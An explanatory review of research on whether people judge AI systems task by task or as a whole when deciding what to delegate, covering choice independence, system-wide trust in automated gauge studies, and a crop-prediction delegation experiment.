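# Do people judge an AI system task by task or as a whole when they decide what to delegate?

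## What does it mean to judge an AI system task by task or jointly?

Someone who judges an AI system task by task decides whether to delegate a task by considering only how well the system does that task and how well they could do it themselves. Someone who judges jointly also considers how well the system does other tasks. Suppose a person uses the same assistant to correct the grammar of a letter and to plan a week in Portugal. The corrected letter reads well, but the itinerary schedules a museum visit on a day the museum is closed. When deciding whether to have the assistant correct another letter, a person judging task by task would ignore the mistake in the itinerary, while a person judging jointly would take it into account.

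The difference matters in practice because assistants of this kind do some tasks better than others. If people judge jointly, improving trip planning also changes how much they use the grammar checker, and a failure on one task can turn them away from using the assistant for other tasks where it would have helped.

### Delegation and reliance

Delegation means letting the AI's output stand in place of one's own answer or decision. People can do this before or after they see the output, and Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied both in the same players in *AI, Take the Wheel*. In the study, 23 experienced trivia players teamed up with 16 AI agents built on language models. In one phase of the game, a team chose whether to let an AI teammate answer freely or to mute it, without knowing what it would answer. In the other phase, the humans first agreed on an answer, then saw the AI suggestions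 with confidence scores and explanations, and then settled on a final answer. Gor and colleagues call only the blind choice delegation, and they call the informed one adoption. Joint judgement can play a larger part in the blind choice, because the player has little beyond the system's past record to go on and must decide which parts of that record count, while a player who sees a suggestion can weigh the suggestion itself.

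Reliance, the wider term, is how far a person's behaviour, as opposed to their stated attitude, depends on the AI. It is appropriate when the person delegates the tasks that the AI does better than they do and keeps the ones it does worse. Over-reliance is delegating a task that the AI does worse, and under-reliance is keeping a task that it does better. Both problems are older than language models. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work draws on, discusses them as misuse and disuse. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

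Studies use different standards for what counts as a "better" decision. In the informed phase of the trivia game, each question is scored separately. In the published version, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to take a correct suggestion and over-relied on misleading ones in 1.5% (their preprint has 3.9% and 1.7%). The other standard is which performer was more likely to be right, judged before anyone saw the result. The two standards can lead to different conclusions. A person who refuses a system that is right nine times in ten will sometimes refuse a wrong answer, which the first standard counts as a good decision even though the system was likely to be right. When people delegate before seeing the system's answer, expected accuracy is the fairer measure because it is all they could have known.

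### Choice independence and the axiom behind it

Task-by-task judgement received a precise form from Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*. Take a person who prefers to delegate task A when the AI system is good at both A and B. That person should also prefer to delegate A when the system is equally good at A but bad at an unrelated task B. Erlei and colleagues call this condition choice independence. In symbols, write d(a, b) for the share of people who delegate task A to a system with accuracy a on task A and accuracy b on task B. Choice independence then implies that

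d(a, b) = d(a, b′)

for any two levels b and b′. A gap between the two sides is a spillover from B to A. To look for one with the assistant, a researcher would show one group a system that gets 95% of grammar corrections and 90% of travel plans right, show another group a system with 95% and 40%, and compare how often each group delegates the grammar. Such a comparison has a blind spot. If some people delegate more grammar after seeing bad travel plans and others delegate less, the two movements can cancel, and the shares will look independent although few of the individuals are.

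The name comes from decision theory. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on a person's preferences between gambles under which that person acts as if maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. One of those conditions is the independence axiom. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which differs slightly from the original, it reads as follows for all lotteries L₁, L₂ and L₃ and every probability p above 0 and up to 1:

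L₁ ≽ L₂ if and only if {L₁, p; L₃, 1 − p} ≽ {L₂, p; L₃, 1 − p}

The sign ≽ means "is at least as good as, in this person's view", and {L₁, p; L₃, 1 − p} is a mixture that yields lottery L₁ with probability p and lottery L₃ otherwise. In words: if someone likes L₁ at least as much as L₂, then mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must leave that preference as it was. Suppose a person would rather have €40 for certain than toss a coin for €100. Now a die decides whether that choice comes into play at all, and on any roll but a six the person gets €10 instead. The €10 is the same whichever option they picked, so it gives them no reason to switch to the coin. The arithmetic of expected utility shows why. The expected utilities of the two mixtures differ by

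p × [EU(L₁) − EU(L₂)]

because the term for L₃ appears in both and cancels. What remains has the same sign as the original difference.

People violate the axiom in some settings. Erlei and colleagues recount that experimenters have reported violations for decades. Some of these findings have not replicated reliably, but a few patterns have held up, including the certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to a sure outcome.

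Erlei and colleagues apply the idea to delegation by treating one's own forecast and the AI's forecast as two uncertain gambles. That part of the analogy is sound, but the axiom concerns mixtures, in which the person gets either L₁ or L₃, never both. The user of the assistant gets both a corrected letter and a travel plan. Choice independence therefore requires separability, meaning that the user's decision on one task should stay the same whatever happens on the other. The closest relative in decision theory is probably the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as a separability axiom. Under this principle, if two acts have the same consequences whenever an event E does not occur, a preference between them should depend only on what happens when E does occur. The match is still imperfect, because E either occurs or does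 not, whereas the letter and the trip both go ahead.

A perfectly consistent maximiser of expected utility could therefore violate choice independence. Someone who could lose money on a badly planned trip may want to play safe with a job application in the same week, and may proofread it themselves even though the assistant is better at grammar on average. Expected utility theory allows the value of one outcome to depend on the other in this way. Ruling this out requires a further assumption, such as that the total value is the sum of a value for the application and a value for the trip.

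The axiom does imply choice independence directly if an experimenter pays a participant for only one task, picked at random after all the decisions. The two tasks are then branches of one lottery. The result on task B corresponds to L₃ and drops out of the decision on A, exactly as in the formula above. Erlei and colleagues paid each participant for one randomly drawn prediction, so their experiment partly resembles this case. In daily use of an assistant, no task is drawn at random, so a violation of choice independence there should not be taken as a violation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom.

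As Erlei and colleagues note, this all depends on the variations in task B having no informative value for task A. If the assistant planned the trip badly because it misread the request, a sensible user might wonder whether it also misreads sentences. But if it lacked this year's opening hours, the failure has no obvious bearing on how it handles commas. Choice independence is a reasonable demand only in cases like the second, and how many real pairs of tasks are like that is a separate question.

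### Why sensitivity to the task is not enough

People do not treat all tasks alike, but this doesn't show that they judge each task on its own merits. Suppose that among users whose assistant is good at both grammar and trip planning, 80% delegate grammar and 60% delegate trip planning. Among users whose assistant is equally good at grammar but bad at trip planning, the shares are 65% and 20%. Both groups distinguish between the tasks, but the second group's share for grammar is 15 percentage points lower even though the assistant is just as good at it, which violates choice independence. People can also satisfy choice independence without judging well. Someone who never delegates anything satisfies it but gets none of the system's benefits.

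Surveys of what people would delegate are good evidence that people are sensitive to the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them, spread across nine domains of life. Each respondent rated one random task from each domain on a scale from 0 (the AI should do none of it) to 4 (the AI should do all of it). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51. A quarter of the ratings for communication were 4, and nearly a third of those for mental health were 0. Because every respondent rated a task from all nine domains, the differences between domains cannot come from different kinds of people having rated them.

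The same survey suggests that these preferences are more closely associated with trust in the AI for a given task than with general attitude towards AI. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with a preference for about 0.47 of a point more automation, while general attitude showed no clear association. This comparison may understate the role of general attitude, which could influence preferences by raising trust in the AI for each task.

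*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) asked people a similar question about 100 tasks taken from research papers, the media and everyday life. Respondents chose among four arrangements, from a human working alone (1) to full automation (4). No task averaged 3.5 or more, the threshold Lubars and Tan set for a preference for full automation. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the machine's ability, at 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. But people also want to keep some tasks, however well a machine might do them. Respondents rated the machine's ability to read bedtime stories to their child only slightly below its ability to schedule an important business meeting (3.2 against 3.6 out of 5), yet the stories scored 1.8 for delegation and the meeting 3. The averages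 for single tasks deserve caution because each rests on about five answers and respondents agreed little with one another. Each respondent also rated only one task, so the study can't show how the same person judges different tasks, as Wheeler and colleagues' design can.

Neither survey tests choice independence. Respondents read descriptions of tasks that no AI system performed, so neither survey varied a system's quality at one task while holding its quality at another fixed. A person's nine answers in Wheeler and colleagues' survey may well resemble one another, but a general taste for automation could explain that as easily as a bad experience in one domain that affected their answers about the others.

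Behaviour in the trivia tournament supports the same conclusion as the surveys, with the same limit. The teams of Gor and colleagues muted their AI teammates up to 30% more on topics where the agents did worse, such as music and spatial reasoning. Muting an agent stopped it from answering alone but left its suggestions visible in the other phase, so a team could stop delegating blindly and still consult it. In one game, an agent answered Willy Wonka with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. Its team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game, so one error removed the agent's independent answers from every later question. Whether this was rash depends on how well such an error predicts the agent's performance on later questions, which is the same proviso as before.

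### Where spillover can appear

A failure at task B can affect what a person believes about the AI's accuracy at task A, how much the person trusts the system overall, and whether the person delegates A. Lee and See give a reason to distinguish these effects. They borrow a framework from social psychology in which beliefs inform attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A person may trust a system but not use it because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The person's confidence in their own ability also affects the decision.

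Users choose between delegating a task and doing it themselves, so a spillover in beliefs does not always change what they delegate. Suppose a user expects the assistant to get 95% of grammar corrections right, and the bad itinerary lowers that estimate to 85%. A user who expects to get 60% right alone will still delegate, but one who expects to get 90% right will stop.

Overall trust needs the most careful interpretation, because a drop in it after the system fails at task B does not prove joint evaluation. A system that fails at one of its two tasks is less reliable as a whole, and a person who judged strictly task by task would say so on a questionnaire. Evidence of joint evaluation has to come from task A, either from people's beliefs about how well the system does it or from how much of it they delegate. Erlei and colleagues asked about accuracy and confidence for each task, measured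 general trust in the system with a questionnaire, and recorded delegation decisions. The measures did not always agree. In one comparison, participants trusted the uneven system less overall but delegated more of the task it did well.

Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how finely trust follows the parts of a system. When it is high, a person's trust reflects the capabilities of particular functions and modes rather than those of the entire system. Functional specificity differs from what they call "calibration", which is how well the level of trust matches what the automation can do, and a person can have one without the other.

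Suppose an assistant gets 95% of grammar corrections and 40% of travel plans right, while a user working alone gets 70% and 60%. Appropriate reliance would mean delegating the grammar and planning the trip personally. If the user's trust has low functional specificity and settles at the average of the assistant's two scores, 67.5%, it describes the system as a whole quite accurately. But 67.5% is below the user's own 70% at grammar and above their 60% at travel, so they correct the grammar themselves and delegate the trip. They under-rely on the assistant for grammar and over-rely on it for travel, even though their overall trust is well calibrated. If the assistant's travel score rose to 90%, the average would rise to 92.5%, and the same user would start delegating grammar even though the assistant had not improved at it.

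This kind of averaging always moves delegation of A in the same direction as performance on B. Joint evaluation can also work by contrast, when a system's weakness at one task makes its strength at another stand out. Functional specificity alone would not predict this effect. Lee and See suggest that trust with high functional specificity may require specific information about each level of detail in the automation. They also review research on trust between people, which found no reliable relationship between trust in people in general and trust in a specific person. There is therefore little reason to expect a single rating of a system to show how much someone trusts each thing it does.

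## Does one unreliable automated aid lower trust in the aids beside it?

Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, studied this question decades before people delegated tasks to language models, using simulated plants, gauges and aircraft. They distinguished two possible responses to the failure of one part of an automated system. An operator with component-specific trust judges each component separately, so when one fails, their trust in the others doesn't change. An operator with system-wide trust judges the components as a unit, so one failure lowers their trust in all of them. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. One driver loses trust only in the cruise control, while another also loses trust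 in the car's other automated functions.

The second term covers two patterns. In the strict one, the operator forms a single estimate of reliability and applies it to every component. In the looser one, the operator can tell the components apart but still marks the reliable ones down somewhat because of the faulty one. Lopez and colleagues count both as system-wide trust, since they apply the term to any contamination between components. A simple formula keeps the two patterns apart. Write r for the reliability of one aid and m for the average reliability of all the aids in the system. An operator's trust in that aid could then be

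(1 − w) × r + w × m

where w lies between 0 and 1. At 0, trust is component-specific. At 1, every aid gets the same trust. Values in between give a partial "pull down", the literature's name for the loss of trust in a reliable aid that works beside an unreliable one. Real operators need not follow any such formula, but it is a useful reminder that evidence of some pull down is not evidence that people merge all the aids into one.

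### Early studies of process control

The first experiments used a simulated pasteurisation plant, where participants supervise automated equipment and can take manual control. In two such experiments, Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators who came to distrust one function of an automatic component also trusted another function of the same component less. Their distrust did not extend to an independent component in the same plant, or to other systems. Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered their trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance, so indifference to errors does not explain why the distrust spread no further.

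Two related studies, by Lee and Moray in 1992 and 1994, had similar results. As Lopez and colleagues recount, the plant in these studies had three subsystems, which participants could each run by hand or leave to the automation. One subsystem occasionally failed to carry out an action, while the other two performed perfectly. Participants' trust in the two reliable subsystems did not vary with the third's failures.

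The entry for *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* in FORRT's atlas of replication attempts lists one attempt to replicate Muir and Moray's experiments, by Lee and colleagues in 2021, which failed. The failure seems to concern a different result from the one on spreading distrust. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the result that did not replicate as a claim that trust grows first from faith, then from dependability and finally from predictability. The failure is a reason for caution about anything that rests on Muir and Moray's experiments alone, though it does not refute their finding on spreading distrust.

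### The gauge-monitoring task

The idea that people merge several aids into one comes mainly from a different task. Participants fly a simulated unmanned aircraft, which involves following a moving target (pursuit tracking), while watching two gauges for signs of a system failure. Each gauge has its own automated aid that indicates whether a failure is present, and participants can agree with the aid or ignore it. Checking a gauge takes attention away from flying, so trusting an aid saves effort. How often participants agree with each aid is a behavioural measure of their trust in it.

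In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, a conference paper, Keller and Rice (2009) tested 36 participants with two aids of different reliability. Participants did not evaluate the aids independently, and appeared to combine their experience of both into one perceived reliability for the whole system, which is the strict form of system-wide trust. A journal article on the same question, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, appeared online in December 2009 and in print in 2010, so later work cites it under both dates. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the aids in the journal study were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and that one unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one.

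If one aid is 100% reliable and the other 75%, a participant who trusts both at the average of 87.5% makes the same mistake as the user who averaged an assistant's grammar and travel scores. The participant wastes attention checking the first aid's recommendations, which are always right, and accepts too many of the second aid's wrong ones. Discussions of pull down tend to stress the unnecessary checking, but accepting wrong recommendations may well be more dangerous in a cockpit.

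The experiment had several limits, some of which Rice and colleagues acknowledge. The sample was small and came from one university. With only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half of the system, so an operator who judged the system by that aid was ignoring only one other. The flying task also required operators to track a target while watching both gauges, so they may have used one rule for both aids because it was easier to remember. With more time, they might easily have judged the aids separately.

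### More gauges and more information

Rice and Geels (2010) addressed several of these limits. They used four gauges, which raised the ratio of perfect to imperfect aids from 1:1 to 3:1. They removed the flying task, so participants only had to monitor the gauges. The unreliable aid's errors were misses, in which it gave no alert when a failure was present, whereas the earlier work had used false alarms. They also varied how much information and feedback participants received about the aids.

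Information and feedback improved overall performance, but participants' dependence on each aid still reflected system-wide trust in almost every condition. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) report the same pattern in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, which used a four-gauge task with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Their participants also performed better with information and feedback, but their agreement rates still largely reflected system-wide trust.

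These results make a heavy workload less likely as the main explanation, since the effect appeared without a second task. They also suggest that ignorance does not fully explain the effect, because information improved performance but did not stop the faulty aid from lowering trust in the others. Participants could use what they learned to catch more of the faulty aid's errors and still second-guess the good aids more than they should.

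Information changes how people judge an aid that works alone. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports that people who knew the false-alarm rate of a single automated target-recognition system trusted it more than people who did not. Judging several aids separately seems to be harder. Lopez and colleagues describe a later drone study in which feedback on each component stopped participants from trusting all of them equally, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones. In the formula, feedback reduced w, but not to zero.

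Lopez and colleagues cite a flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller (2011) in which system-wide trust, where people judge all the aids as one, worsened performance with every subsystem, however reliable it was. They also find slower responses and more unnecessary checking of subsystems across the wider literature.

If operators fully averaged reliability across aids, one bad aid would lower trust in the others less as the number of good aids grew. With one aid at 70% reliability and the rest at 100%, trust in each perfect aid would fall by 15 percentage points with two aids in total, 7.5 with four and 3.75 with eight. If operators instead judged the whole system by its worst part, their trust in every aid would fall to 70% regardless of the number of aids.

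Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark extended this work to eight gauges in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). The first aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were 100% reliable. According to Rice and colleagues, the experiment had a larger sample than its predecessors, and participants grouped the aids together despite their number. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bad aid matters only when it makes up a large part of the system. But it does not show that people judge a system by its worst part, because the small drop in trust that averaging predicts would also count as system-wide trust. Comparing the size of the effect across the three experiments would not distinguish the two explanations either, since the experiments differed in the type of error and the second task as well as in the number of gauges.

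The eight-gauge design also included a condition in which the first aid was 100% reliable, like the other seven. Only that aid's reliability changes between conditions, so the design closely resembles the test of choice independence that Erlei and colleagues later proposed. Operators often underestimate how reliable automation is even when no other aid fails, so without this comparison, doubts about a perfect aid would be weak evidence that the unreliable one caused them.

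### Why false alarms and misses might spread differently

An aid that watches for failures can raise a false alarm or miss a failure. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two corresponding kinds of dependence. Compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means not acting when there is no alarm. This section calls the second kind "reliance on silence", since "reliance" usually has a broader meaning. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* links compliance to trust in signals and reliance on silence to trust in the absence of signals. Its hypothesis is that false alarms damage the first kind of trust and misses damage the second, through independent processes.

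An example shows why a sensible operator would treat false alarms and misses differently. Suppose an aid gives 100 readings, and a failure is present in 50 of them. If the aid is 70% reliable, it makes 30 errors. The table compares an aid whose errors are all false alarms with one whose errors are all misses.

| | Errors are false alarms | Errors are misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 50 | 20 |
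| False alarms | 30 | 0 |
| Correct silences | 20 | 50 |
| Misses | 0 | 30 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 62.5% | 100% |
| Chance that silence is right | 100% | 62.5% |

Both aids have the same overall reliability, but an operator should respond to them in opposite ways. With the first, the operator should check every alarm but can safely skip checking the gauge when the aid is silent. With the second, the operator should act on every alarm and check the gauge when the aid is silent. A single reliability figure doesn't show this difference, and a single question about trust wouldn't either.

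If compliance (trust in an aid's alarms) and reliance (trust in its silence) are independent and spread separately between aids, false alarms from the first gauge should make operators doubt the alarms of the other seven but not their silences. Misses should do the reverse. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) tested this in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, the conference version of the eight-gauge experiment, by having the first aid produce either false alarms or misses. Both errors reduced dependence on the seven perfect aids. But false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did, which does not fit the idea that the two spread separately. The false alarms seem to have lowered operators' general trust in the other aids.

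Part of the reason may be that false alarms are easier to notice. An operator who responds to an alarm and finds nothing wrong learns at once that the aid has erred, and has also lost time. A miss may go unnoticed unless the operator checks the gauge or receives feedback. The evidence is uneven, however. In the target-recognition study, trust was no lower when more of the system's errors were false alarms, although the researchers had expected false alarms to be more noticeable.

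A change in working habits could also explain the result. Suppose false alarms annoy an operator so much that they stop consulting the aids and read every gauge directly. Compliance and reliance on silence would then fall for all eight gauges, even if the operator trusted the other seven aids as much as before. Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish this change in habits from a loss of trust.

False alarms are not always the worse error overall. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* studied alerting systems for people doing a second task at the same time. It concludes that systems prone to misses appear harmful and that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified; a ratio of four false alarms to each miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task. Someone designing a single aid might therefore set it to raise alarms readily. On a panel of eight aids, the same setting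 could make operators slower to believe the other seven, and testing that aid alone would not reveal this effect.

### How far the gauge studies apply to AI

The aids in these experiments were separate devices that all did the same job, whereas an assistant that corrects grammar and plans trips is one device that does different jobs. It is not obvious which difference matters more. If people judge whatever looks like a single unit as a whole, spillover within an AI assistant should be at least as strong as spillover between gauges. Muir and Moray's result supports this, because distrust spread between functions of one component but not to the next component. Their experiment is therefore the closest of these early studies to an AI assistant, although the assistant's tasks may have far less in common than two functions of a machine in a plant.

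If people instead generalise between tasks that look alike, the gauge studies probably overstate how far a loss of trust would spread between an assistant's tasks. An aid's error on one gauge is more obviously relevant to how a similar aid will do on the next gauge than a bad itinerary is to how well an assistant handles commas. This would also explain why the loss of trust spread more in the gauge studies than in the pasteurisation studies, if operators saw the plant's subsystems as less interchangeable than a row of gauges. But similarity cannot be the only influence, because in a survey by Rice and colleagues, people who imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake also reported less trust in devices as different as the autopilot and the landing gear.

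Reliability is also simpler for a gauge aid than for a language model. The aid repeatedly decides whether a failure is present, so "70% reliable" has a clear meaning and participants can learn it from experience. An assistant's accuracy at planning trips may depend on the country, the season and the wording of the request, and the user may never find out that a cheaper train was available. With so little direct evidence about each function, users have more reason to judge it by what they know of the whole system, so spillover could be larger than in the laboratory.

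The timing of the decision supports the same conclusion. In the gauge task, participants see the aid's recommendation and can compare it with the gauge before deciding, whereas people who delegate a task before seeing any of the system's work have to rely more on its past record.

Another reason for caution is that much of this research used university students, who had not used the equipment for long and had little to lose if they misjudged it. The theory in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* holds that trust guides dependence only when the operator faces a clear choice and some risk, so behaviour in a low-stakes laboratory task may be a poor measure of trust. Experience may matter too. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that experienced pilots kept their trust in reliable drones when one drone in the group was unreliable. Most users of AI assistants are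 not experts in this sense, but many use the same system every day, unlike students in a single session.

Stephen Rice also co-authored all the gauge experiments described here, so they do not independently confirm one another. Lopez and colleagues cite replications by other researchers, mainly with drones, so the effect is unlikely to be limited to one laboratory or one display. Their own experiment, with 82 students and a simulated smart home, suggests that the effect can be stronger on the trust people report than on their behavior. A single voice assistant controlled the lights in four rooms. When it became unreliable in one room, participants' trust changed for every room, but they used the automation less only in the room where it failed.

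## Does an AI's failure at one task change what people delegate in another?

The gauge studies changed the reliability of one device in a row of similar devices. Erlei and colleagues instead gave people a single AI system that did two jobs, and changed how well it did only one of them. This directly tests choice independence, the principle that people's delegation of one task to an AI should not depend on how it performs at an unrelated one. The researchers registered their plans in advance and recruited 611 people from the US and the UK through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants.

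### Two crops and one AI system

Participants played a farmer who predicts how much water two fictional crops need. Every round gave them three numbers: hours of sunshine a day (S), average temperature in degrees Fahrenheit (T) and wind speed in kilometres an hour (W). The crops' needs, in thousands of gallons, followed two formulas that participants had to work out from examples:

Easy crop ("Meemmaseed"): 40 + 0.1 × S + 0.9 × W + noise

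Hard crop ("Vussanut"): 40 + 0.15 × S + 0.55 × T − 0.3 × W + noise

Participants learned that temperature does not affect the easy crop and that the crop is very sensitive to wind, so they could do well by watching one number. They got no such rule for the hard crop, where all three numbers matter and wind lowers the need for water. In the paid rounds, participants' own predictions were off by about 8 to 9 units on average for the easy crop and 12 to 14 for the hard one. 40% had at least a fair amount of confidence in their own predictions for the easy crop, compared with 13% for the hard crop.

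Participants first saw a table of 20 simulated rounds for each crop, with the weather, the water the crop needed, the AI's prediction and its error, plus a chart of the errors. They then made 10 unpaid practice predictions for each crop, and after each one they saw the AI's prediction and the right answer beside their own. By the time money was at stake, every participant had seen 30 of the AI's predictions for each crop, so they didn't have to guess how good it was at one crop from how it did at the other.

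In each of the ten paid rounds that followed, participants entered their own predictions for both crops and then decided, separately for each crop, whether to let the AI's prediction replace theirs. They could not see the AI's predictions and got no feedback afterwards. A prediction earned 35 coins, minus one coin for each unit of error. One randomly drawn prediction determined the bonus, at 14 coins to the pound.

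### Substitutes and complements

An AI system is a substitute if it is strong where its user is strong, and a complement if it is strong where the user is weak. Earlier work applied this distinction within one kind of task. For example, in *You Complete Me* (Zhang, Lee and Carter, 2022), participants identified objects with help from assistants whose expertise ranged from completely overlapping with their own to perfectly complementing it. Erlei and colleagues applied the distinction across two tasks.

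The best-possible AI used the correct formula for both crops, so only the noise kept it from a perfect prediction, and nobody could beat it in the long run. The substitute used the correct formula for the easy crop but made systematic errors on the hard one. The complement did the reverse. Despite its name, the substitute was still useful, because at least 95% of participants, even with the rule, did worse on the easy crop than an AI that used the correct formula. Everyone who wanted to earn more should therefore have delegated whichever crop the AI predicted well, and most should have kept any crop it predicted badly.

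Each of these three systems appeared in two environments, making six conditions. The labels "Cont" (continuous) and "Rare" describe the noise in the environment (the unpredictable part of each crop's need for water), not the AI's systematic errors, which were always of the opposite type. Continuous noise shifted the right answer by up to 5 units in every round. Rare noise shifted it by up to 27 units in 20% of rounds and had no effect in the rest. The average shift was nearly the same in both environments.

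| Condition | Noise in the environment | AI's extra error, easy crop | AI's extra error, hard crop | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP_Cont (best possible) | Small, every round | None | None | 102 |
| Subst_Cont (substitute) | Small, every round | None | 30 units, half the time | 103 |
| Compl_Cont (complement) | Small, every round | 24 units, half the time | None | 100 |
| BP_Rare (best possible) | Large, one round in five | None | None | 101 |
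| Subst_Rare (substitute) | Large, one round in five | None | 13 to 17 units, every time | 100 |
| Compl_Rare (complement) | Large, one round in five | 10 to 14 units, every time | None | 105 |

Participants in Subst_Cont saw an AI that was never far off on the easy crop but was badly wrong on the hard crop about half the time. Participants in Subst_Rare saw an AI that was exactly right on the easy crop in most rounds and moderately wrong on the hard crop in every round.

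### What people delegated

If people judge each crop separately, they should delegate the easy crop equally often to the best-possible AI and to the substitute, since both predict it equally well. They should also delegate the hard crop equally often to the best-possible AI and to the complement. Making both comparisons in each of the two noise environments gives four tests.

| Crop delegated | Noise | AI good at both crops | AI fails at the other crop | p-value (t-test) |
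|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Continuous | 46% | 35% | 0.034 |
| Easy | Rare | 52% | 41% | 0.038 |
| Hard | Continuous | 78% | 73% | 0.22 |
| Hard | Rare | 71% | 82% | 0.015 |

The AI's failures on the hard crop lowered delegation of the easy crop by 11 percentage points in both environments. This is the same "pull down" effect as in the gauge studies, but within a single system. When the AI failed on the easy crop, delegation of the hard crop was 5 points lower with continuous noise, a difference that chance could easily produce, but 11 points higher with rare noise. Erlei and colleagues call this increase surprising, and averaging across the two crops cannot explain it.

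People still paid most attention to the crop they were deciding about. In regressions that account for each person making ten decisions, a systematic error on the easy crop lowered delegation of that crop by 20 points with continuous noise and 27 with rare noise. A systematic error on the hard crop lowered delegation of the easy crop by about 8 points with continuous noise and 6 with rare noise. Participants therefore kept their judgements of the two crops partly separate.

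### Beliefs and trust

After the paid rounds, participants rated their confidence in the AI's predictions and in their own for each crop. They also estimated how many units the AI's predictions and their own were off by on average, and filled in the questionnaire on general trust.

With continuous noise, participants' beliefs changed along with their behaviour. When the AI failed on the hard crop, they had less confidence in its predictions for the easy crop relative to their own, and thought its advantage there was smaller. Its record on the easy crop was the same in both groups, with an average error of about 2.5 units. Participants who saw the AI fail also found it less reliable, predictable and trustworthy overall, but so would people who judged strictly task by task.

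When noise was rare, participants whose AI failed on the hard crop delegated the easy crop less than the other group did, even though the two groups' confidence and accuracy estimates for the easy crop did not differ significantly. Erlei and colleagues conclude that these participants could judge the AI's accuracy crop by crop but did not act on that judgement alone. If so, correct beliefs about each task may not be enough to make people delegate well.

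That conclusion is tentative because, with about 100 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in beliefs. Participants also answered the questions after making their decisions, so their answers may not reflect what they thought while deciding. Finally, their estimates of the AI's average error don't show how certain they felt about those estimates. A participant might think the AI is usually 3 units off on the easy crop and still worry that it will one day fail there as it does on the hard crop. This group's lower general trust would be consistent with that worry.

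With rare noise, participants also rated the complement as less reliable and trustworthy than the best-possible AI, but they had more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop and delegated that crop more often. A designer who looked only at the trust questionnaire would have wrongly predicted that they would delegate it less often.

### What the spillover cost

The published error figures allow a rough estimate of what participants lost. In Subst_Cont, their own predictions for the easy crop were off by 8.25 units on average in the paid rounds and the AI's by 2.51, so the AI's advantage was about 5.7 units. Each unit was worth one coin. With 11 percentage points less delegation, the average loss was

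0.11 × 5.7 ≈ 0.6 coins a round

out of a possible 35, or between four and five pence if that prediction set the bonus. The same calculation for Subst_Rare gives about 0.7 coins.

This assumes that the people who stopped delegating were typical participants. They may well have been better than average at the easy crop, since people who predict well have less to gain from the AI. When the AI made systematic errors on that crop, participants who did better than the AI delegated only 10% to 20% of their predictions, while those who did worse delegated 55%. If the people who stopped delegating were off by only 4 units on average, the loss in Subst_Cont would fall to less than 0.2 coins a round. If they were mostly poor forecasters, it would be larger than 0.6.

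General reluctance to use the AI cost participants more than four times what the spillover added. Even in BP_Cont, where the AI was as good as possible at both crops, they made 54% of the easy-crop predictions themselves, which on the same assumption cost them about 2.9 coins a round. In these conditions, the AI's failure at the easy crop led people to delegate more of the hard crop. This unexpected rise was worth about 1.2 coins a round, because the AI's advantage on the hard crop was around 11 units.

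The cost is low partly because, under the payment rule, an error of 8 units costs only 8 coins. An 11-point fall in delegation would matter far more if each bad decision did serious harm, as a missed diagnosis can.

### How firm the results are

The estimates of the 11-point falls are imprecise. The reported test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 21 points for each, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the estimate. The result for the hard crop with continuous noise is also uncertain. It is compatible with anything from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 3, so it is not evidence that people kept the crops separate in that condition.

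Running four tests also raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. A Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125, and none of the four t-tests has a p-value below that. Erlei and colleagues based their main conclusions on the regressions instead. They corrected those with the Westfall–Young method, which resamples the data to account for how the tests are related and is usually less strict than Bonferroni.

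With that correction, the fall for the easy crop under continuous noise is significant at the 1% level in the basic regression. The paper's main text describes the fall under rare noise as significant in the regressions too, but it reaches the 5% level only when the regression also includes participants' numeracy and attitude to risk. The regressions also give smaller effects than the raw shares, at 7.6 and 5.6 points instead of 11, which would lower the cost estimates to about 0.4 coins a round or slightly less.

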